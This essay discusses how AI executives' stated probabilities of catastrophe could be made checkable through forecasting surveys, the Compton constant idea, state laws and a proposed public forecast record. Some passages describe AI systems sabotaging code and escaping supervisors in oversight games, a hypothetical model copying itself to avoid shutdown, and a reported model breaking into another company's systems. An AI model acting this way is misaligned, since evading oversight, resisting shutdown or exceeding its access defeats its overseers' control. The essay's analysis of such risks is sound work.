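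The institute also invited everyone on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei were all on the 2023 list. Twelve people from the two lists joined, but Murphy and colleagues don't name them and quote panellists' reasoning anonymously. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the four executives has ever answered.

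### The panel's estimates of catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast AI catastrophes, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists also gave forecasts conditional on two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

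| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The last column doesn't show that executives who talk about 10% or 25% are exaggerating, because most of them gave no deadline and Amodei's 25% could include disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. The panel's answers also varied greatly with the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

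In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another group of experts gave still higher figures for a much nearer date. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But the study's definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, the collapse of democratic norms, or $100 billion in damage, which is about as much as a bad hurricane causes.

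One question in the same survey shows why a written rule is useful. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both. If the question had only been whether a government would "crack down on AI", optimists and pessimists could both have claimed to be right.

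The Forecasting Research Institute has also made mistakes with definitions. Its first report on the panel gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events in 2030. A panellist could be certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose it and still think they would be wrong. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

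### A panel that expected slower progress

The panel that gave low estimates of catastrophe also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by 2030. AI was solving 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

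In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer and panellist Benjamin Todd compares his published forecasts with the results. He had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". In his assessment, superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

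The panel's members thought rapid progress would make catastrophe by 2050 about five times as likely, and progress has been faster than most of them expected. If they apply their own conditional forecasts consistently, their overall figure of 2% should have moved towards 5%. The panel's figure is therefore not a neutral standard for judging whether an executive's is exaggerated.

LEAP can track changes in forecasters' views by asking the same people the same question again. It first did this in April and May 2026, asking how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had given nine months earlier. The experts' average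 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Many individual answers changed by more than the averages did. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. A survey that questioned a new sample each time would have found the slight increase in average expectations but almost none of these individual changes. Some of the movement is probably noise, since few people would place a technology at the same point on such a scale twice. But the participants had no reputation at stake in their first answer, and about a quarter of them gave a substantially different one within a year.

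### Forecasts made by AI systems

People get tired of answering the same questions, so in September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which asks AI models instead. It runs every week, and each model does its own web research before giving a probability and a short justification (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) published AI models' answers from 10 September. There were four models at launch: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their answers.

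| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Harford reported a chance of under 0.5% that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. Both figures match this table. But he reported a chance of under 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and the launch figure was 6%. He may have looked in a later week, after the models' forecasts had changed, or he may have made a mistake.

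In AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, a loss can reach each level through deaths, illness or economic damage, and 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in damage. The models' figure for "100,000 deaths or equivalent" can therefore be high even when they don't predict many deaths.

The day before the models answered, Paul Christiano had published a forecast of a 4% risk of irreversible loss of control over the next year, 400 times the models' 0.01%. Such a loss of control needn't kill a tenth of humanity, but this difference in definition could explain the gap only if loss of control were far more likely than deaths on that scale.

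The launch announcement misquoted Amodei as giving a 25% chance of "human extinction within the next few decades". He had given that chance of things going "really, really badly", with no deadline. The institute then contrasted the misquoted forecast with experts' 2% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050, which makes the disagreement look far larger than his words justify. Journalists, who have less expertise in defining forecasts, can easily make the same mistake.

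AI models are now good at ordinary forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that could easily be chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argued that researchers now need to learn how far this skill extends to less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones. A question about mass death by 2050 is even further from ordinary forecasting than those are.

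The weekly figure can also change without any news, because the institute uses the highest-scoring models available and the line-up will change. At the launch, Opus 5's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. If a new model that answered 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%, even if the other three forecasts stayed the same. To detect a real change in the forecasts, a reader would have to follow one model at a time.

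AIRO gives some idea of how much public news alone would change a well-informed forecaster's estimates, which is useful when an executive says that recent events changed her mind. It cannot draw on executives' private views or their companies' unpublished tests.

### People who influence what they forecast

Economists have regularly collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger cited these surveys as an example of how researchers could track beliefs about existential risk. Most of the people in those surveys are observers, and there are closer precedents for forecasts by people who, like AI executives, help decide what happens.

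Researchers at Duke University began surveying chief financial officers every quarter in the 1990s. They asked what the American stock market would return over the next year. Each executive gave a best guess, a low figure with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be worse, and a high figure with a one-in-ten chance that it would be better. The return should fall between the low and high figures 80% of the time.

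Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey examined more than 13,300 of these forecasts in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). The actual return fell inside the executives' ranges only 36% of the time. If returns follow a bell curve and the best guesses were about right, the ranges were little more than a third as wide as they should have been.

The forecasts covered only about ten years, and every executive surveyed in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, so one crash could make thousands of forecasts wrong at once. But the ranges were much narrower than the market's usual swings, so bad luck can't fully explain the errors.

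Finance chiefs can't move the stock market and had little to gain by misleading the researchers about it, so their forecast ranges were most likely honest, though much too narrow. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies, which they can influence. So when an AI executive gives a suspiciously exact figure for something nobody can know, overconfidence explains it at least as well as a wish to deceive.

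The researchers could also compare some executives' answers with their companies' conduct. Companies whose finance chiefs gave narrower ranges tended to invest and borrow more. This is what one would expect if the executives believed their answers, though other differences between the companies might explain it. An opinion poll can provide this kind of evidence only if the researchers know who gave each answer.

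The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, surveys people with far more power over the outcomes they forecast. In 2007 it began publishing its policymakers' projections for growth, unemployment and inflation four times a year, and in 2012 it added the interest rate each of them thinks appropriate. Up to 19 policymakers answer, and the Fed publishes their interest-rate projections as dots on a chart, without names.

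In December 2021 the median policymaker expected an interest rate of 0.9% at the end of 2022. The actual rate was about 4.4%. The policymakers set the rate themselves, but they missed because inflation, which they had expected to fall to 2.6%, came in at nearly 6%. An executive can be just as wrong about how cautious her own company will be without having lied about her plans.

The Fed tells its policymakers to base their projections on the interest-rate path they personally consider right. This makes the projections easier to give, but it makes the long-run ones nearly useless as a measure of danger. Since 2012 the policymakers' long-run projection for inflation has been 2%, because 2% is the target and each of them assumes policy that achieves it. If AI executives could assume that everyone took suitable precautions, they would presumably all forecast good outcomes.

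Some evidence suggests that policymakers have used forecasts to influence one another. Peter Tillmann studied individual Fed forecasts from the 1990s in *Strategic Forecasting on the FOMC* (2011). The presidents of the regional reserve banks take turns voting on interest rates, and a forecast was one of the few ways those without a vote could still affect the decision. Tillmann found that non-voters who favoured higher rates tended to forecast more inflation than their colleagues did, and non-voters who favoured lower rates tended to forecast less.

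Sincere expectations of more inflation may have led people to favour higher rates, but they wouldn't easily explain why the pattern appeared among the non-voters in particular. The result is a reason for caution about the probabilities AI executives state, because they often can't set policy themselves but know that legislators are listening.

### What anonymity gains and loses

| Survey | How often people answer | What it can reveal | Whether the public learns who said what |
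|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Several times in four months | Disagreement, and whether argument reduces it | No |
| Disagreement study | Repeatedly over eight weeks | Disagreement, and which events would reduce it | No |
| LEAP | Monthly, but seldom the same question | Mostly disagreement; changes of belief when it repeats a question | Only if a panellist discloses it |
| AIRO | Weekly | Changes in AI models' forecasts | Yes, model by model |
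| Duke survey | Quarterly | Overconfidence | No |
| Federal Reserve | Four times a year | Changes in the group's expectations | After a delay of years |

Repeating a survey is not enough to show whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose one Fed policymaker raises her projection from 3% to 4% in the same quarter that another lowers his from 4% to 3%. The chart of projections looks the same as before. If a policymaker who said 3% retires and a successor says 4%, the chart changes even though nobody changed their mind.

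Organisers can avoid this problem without naming people by giving each forecaster a permanent code number. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, the oldest quarterly survey of American economic forecasts, publishes individual answers this way, and LEAP's organisers can also match each panellist's answers. Researchers can then follow all of one person's forecasts over time and test whether they change too much.

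A code number hides people's identities less well in a small group. In September 2025, one of the Fed's dots was far below all the others. Reporters guessed that it belonged to Stephen Miran, who had joined the board that week, and he confirmed it. There are only a handful of chief executives at leading AI companies, so colleagues and journalists could probably identify who made a distinctive forecast even more easily.

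Anonymity mainly helps respondents to be candid. An Anthropic researcher who thinks the risk is 40% can tell LEAP so without the figure appearing in a headline beside the company's name, and can say 15% next year without having to explain the change. Finance chiefs, too, would probably be less willing to estimate how badly the market or their own company might do if their answers were public.

Checking whether an executive's public statements are sincere requires something to compare them with, and in an anonymous survey, readers can't tell which answers are that executive's. If half the executives in such a survey gave a 30% chance of catastrophe while all of them were telling reporters it was "very low", at least some would be misleading the public, but nobody outside the survey could tell which ones.

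The way the Fed released its older forecasts suggests a compromise. It attached names to them, but only about ten years later. The names let Tillmann connect each forecast with the policymaker's views on interest rates. The delay spared policymakers immediate embarrassment but still left them answerable eventually. Ten years is a long time to wait for AI executives' answers, though, because several executives expect the most dangerous period to be over by then.

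## Designing a public forecast record for executives

AI executives could make their statements about catastrophe much easier to check by answering the same questions on fixed dates, in public and under their own names. None appears to do this yet. Researchers and campaigners have asked companies for something similar, while legislators have asked for much less. Executives could base most of the procedure on existing forecasting surveys.

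### Max Tegmark's Compton constant

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark wanted companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence. He said it wasn't enough for them to feel good about their safety, and that they "have to calculate the percentage". Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in building powerful AI. He named the probability the Compton constant after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the 1945 test of the first atomic bomb after calculating that the chance of a runaway fusion reaction was slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules.

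Compton gave his number in an interview fourteen years after the test, so it shows what he remembered in 1959. A dated note from July 1945 would be better evidence of what he believed when he made the decision.

Tegmark and three of his students had already attempted a calculation for AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They had AI models play games in which one model supervises another that is trying to get past it. In one game, the supervisor looks for sabotage hidden in a computer program. In another, it tries to stop the other model from escaping in a role-played crisis. They then estimated how well supervision would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. They assumed that the last model was 400 points above the first on a chess-style rating scale, where a gap that size means the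 stronger player wins about ten games in eleven.

The whole chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% in the sabotage game and 9.4% in the escape game. Tegmark told The Guardian there was a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, which is close to the failure rates in the last three games but well above the debating game's rate of about 48%. Any estimate based on these games therefore depends heavily on which one is most like the real problem, and nobody knows which is. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that a game about escape differs from a real escape.

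To test an executive's sincerity, listeners need her own probability, which even a much better calculation wouldn't provide. If a company's formula gives 90%, the chief executive could publish that figure while privately believing 5%, because she thinks the formula leaves out most of the company's safeguards.

No company appears to have published a Compton constant, but Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others listed the idea as a promising kind of research in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), where they noted that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Tegmark's involvement makes the listing weak evidence that other researchers found the calculation convincing.

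### The Future of Life Institute's index

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also publishes the closest thing to an existing record of executives' statements. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, one of which is how openly their leaders discuss extreme risks. The reviewers consider how often, how specifically and how prominently leaders mention catastrophe. They don't require a number, so a chief executive could do well without ever giving one.

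The institute also sent the companies a survey in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the other four didn't. The questions covered whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, but not the probability of catastrophe.

The index shows why a record needs strict rules about dates and sources. It attributes Dario Amodei's 25% estimate to his January 2026 essay, but he gave it at the Axios conference four months earlier. The Future of Life Institute also removed Yann LeCun's dismissal of extinction fears from the 2026 edition because he had left Meta. That makes sense in a report card on companies, but a record of people's beliefs should keep tracking LeCun after he changes jobs.

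The institute is not a neutral keeper of the record either, because it gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. An executive who opposes the ban would have some reason to distrust how the institute would treat her forecasts.

In December 2025 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who reviews companies for the index, asked for proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times higher. But Russell was asking for proof of safety, and an executive can be sincere about a risk she can't reduce.

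The LessWrong post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* states an older proposal in its title. One commenter doubted that a statement on a company's website would add much to what its chief executive already says in interviews. That is probably true of another general warning, but dated answers to the same question over time would add something.

### What laws and agreements require

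California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, does not require AI developers to state a probability of catastrophe. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The assessments come closest to a forecast, but according to CalMatters' digest of the bill, large developers need only submit a summary, which could describe the risk as "low" without giving a probability.

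The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that violations can bring civil penalties. This is the nearest thing in these rules to a penalty for insincerity, but the state would probably need evidence of what the executive believed to prove a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

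New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement obliges them to state a probability of catastrophe.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way of enforcing these promises, and they don't include a forecast.

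The companies' own proposals for legislation are similar. Anthropic has suggested that developers publish their safety frameworks and summarise their tests of each new model. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes OpenAI's request for capability tiers, independent assessments, incident reports and testing before release. A draft federal bill, *The Great American AI Act*, mentions the "magnitude" of a model's catastrophic risks, a word that could mean how likely a disaster is or only how bad it would be.

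These rules all concern what a company does about risk, so an executive can follow them without revealing whether she puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 25%.

### A procedure in eight steps

Nobody has tried the following procedure on AI executives. Most of the steps have a precedent, named where it applies, and the other details are invented.

1. Write operationalized questions, like those in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, and keep them unchanged. If someone finds a flaw in the wording, the keeper adds a corrected question and continues to ask the old one.
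2. Ask for conditional forecasts as well. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked for the risk under slow and rapid progress. Executives could also estimate the risk if the leading companies slowed down together.
3. Accept ranges, but ask for a best guess too, as Duke University's survey of finance chiefs did. An AI executive might answer "5% to 20%, best guess 10%".
4. Add indicator questions that resolve within a year, and ask in advance how each result would change the main forecast. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement made similar estimates.
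5. Collect answers on the same four dates each year, as the Federal Reserve does, and publish all of them together. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) observes that a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. Similarly, a company that published an alarming forecast alone would attract all the headlines.
6. Require a written reason whenever a best guess changes by more than a quarter of its previous value. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks AI models to justify their forecasts, but the threshold is invented.
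7. Store every answer with its date and never overwrite it. Joe Carlsmith followed this rule when he raised his estimate. Anthropic's proposal would make companies keep old safety frameworks for at least five years, though a forecast about 2036 needs to last longer. The keeper could also publish a digital fingerprint of each answer, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.
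8. Choose a keeper with no stake in the answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters. A university or a national statistics office could do the same for AI, with money that the companies can't withdraw.

An auditor then reviews each change. The auditor should preferably be someone other than the keeper, because the person who wrote a question may be slow to admit that it was unclear.

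### One executive over four quarters

Suppose Ruth Calder, the head of a fictional AI company, joins the record in January 2027. She estimates the probability that, by 31 December 2036, humans will permanently lose control to AI, the probability that somebody will build superintelligence by then, and the probability that humans will permanently lose control by then if somebody does build it. She thinks a loss of control would require superintelligence, so her first probability should equal the second multiplied by the third.

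She also answers two indicator questions with a deadline of 31 December 2027. One is whether a named group of outside testers will report that a leading model copied itself to another computer and avoided shutdown. The other is whether the five largest developers will sign an agreement to slow down, with outside inspections.

| Calder's best guess | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
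| Loss of control by end of 2036 | 10% | 20% | 8%, corrected to 20% | 6% |
| Superintelligence by end of 2036 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Loss of control, if somebody builds superintelligence | 25% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Testers report an escape by end of 2027 | 20% | Happened | Happened | Happened |
| Slowdown agreement by end of 2027 | 20% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Auditor's label | First answers | Reasoned change | Changed question | Unexplained shift |

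In January, Calder also says how the testers' findings would change her main figure, which is currently 10%. She will raise it to 20% if they report an escape by the end of the year and lower it to 7.5% if they don't. She gives the escape a 20% chance, so the average of the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%.

The testers report an escape in March. In April, Calder doubles her main figure to 20% and cites the report. The auditor confirms that the question hasn't changed, that the evidence emerged after January, and that Calder moved to the figure she had said such evidence would justify. He labels this a reasoned change. If she had jumped to 40%, he would have asked why an event she had already considered raised her estimate so much, though she might still have had an honest answer.

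In July, she lowers her main figure to 8%, explaining that she doesn't think AI is likely to kill everyone. But the question is about losing control, which people could survive, and her other two answers, 40% and 50%, still multiply to 20%. The auditor points this out and she corrects the figure. The keeper then opens a separate question about extinction, with 8% as her first answer. If the record had contained only the main question, readers might have thought she had become much less worried.

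In October, Calder answers 6% and writes that she is "encouraged by our progress on safety". The auditor asks whether she is still answering the original question, and she confirms that she is. Her three answers are consistent with each other, so she hasn't made an arithmetic mistake. The passage of time explains very little of the drop, because if the risk were spread evenly up to 2036, six months without a catastrophe would lower 20% to about 19%.

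The indicators don't explain the fall either. Calder thinks an agreement to slow down would reduce the risk, but she now gives such an agreement only a 5% chance. The testers found an escape, yet her new estimate of 6% is lower than the 7.5% she had said she would give if they found none. Her company also plans to sell shares in November. The auditor labels the change an unexplained shift.

This label doesn't mean Calder is lying. Her researchers may have found a much better way to control AI systems, and the company may want to keep it secret from competitors. The auditor could offer to read the results in confidence and publish only whether they support the change. If she refuses, the label stays, and readers can see whether her figure rises again in January, after the share sale.

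The auditor would still miss an executive who always stated half her true probability of a loss of control.

### Objections to the record

The company's lawyers would probably want to write the answers. The result could resemble Anthropic's prospectus, which warned of existential risks without saying how likely they were. Requiring a percentage would leave lawyers less room for vagueness. A Senate committee could also put the same questions to every chief executive in person, and Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on senators to meet about the danger from AI. But lawyers could choose the percentage too. They might pick a low, round number and advise the executive never to change it, which would leave the auditor nothing to review.

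People also tend to stay too close to a number they have already seen or given, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who said 10% last quarter will probably start from 10% this quarter, even if she would choose 20% when answering for the first time. The keeper could hide her earlier answers and ask for the chance of superintelligence before the overall risk. That might help with a minor question, but she will remember a figure that newspapers have quoted for months. Making changes less embarrassing would probably help more. Once a year, everyone could answer afresh and say "my old figure was wrong" without having to cite new evidence. Carlsmith did roughly this. The keeper can't prevent newspapers from putting an executive's admission in a headline, though, and they might.

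Campaigners would use the numbers to argue their case, with supporters of a slowdown quoting the highest forecast and opponents the lowest. Tegmark openly hopes that a shared figure would change policy. The keeper can publish the definitions beside the answers and refuse to rank people, though journalists could easily rank them anyway. The greater danger is that executives would start to choose their figures to influence legislation, as some Federal Reserve policymakers may have done with inflation forecasts. The keeper could seal the answers for two years and publish only their digital fingerprints in the meantime. This would stop anyone from using a forecast to influence this year's bill, but it would also withhold the forecasts from the legislators voting on that bill.

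The most common objection is that these numbers are falsely precise, and it is partly right. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passenger can easily refuse because he knows the odds. Häggström argues that nobody has reliable odds for the release of a new AI model. This uncertainty matters less when the aim is to learn what an executive believes, and the record accepts ranges.

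Ranges as wide as Jan Leike's 10% to 90% don't help much. The record's keeper can insist on a best guess, but an executive who doesn't have one will have to invent it, and the auditor will then spend time explaining changes in an invented number.

Legal risk is the objection most likely to keep executives from taking part. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action because one of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A lawyer suing Calder's company could show a jury her April answer as evidence that she foresaw a disaster, and her October answer as evidence that she misled investors. Under SB 53 she could be penalised for a misleading statement about her models but has no duty to state a probability, so a cautious lawyer would tell her to say nothing.

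Staying silent also carries legal risks. The New York Times has already obtained company emails about the safety testing of OpenAI's models, according to Duball, so an executive can't count on keeping private worries private. Legislators could protect honest forecasts in the record from lawsuits, as American law does with many forecasts of company earnings. But if the protection covered only honest forecasts, a court would have to decide what the executive really believed, which outsiders can't observe. Protecting every forecast would avoid that problem but let executives lie without any legal risk.

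Compulsory participation would prevent executives from staying silent, but a law that forced them to state an opinion would probably face a free-speech challenge in American courts. A voluntary record would be easier to start. The first executives to join would probably be those whose lawyers saw little danger in their answers, so the people whose sincerity the public most doubts might never take part.
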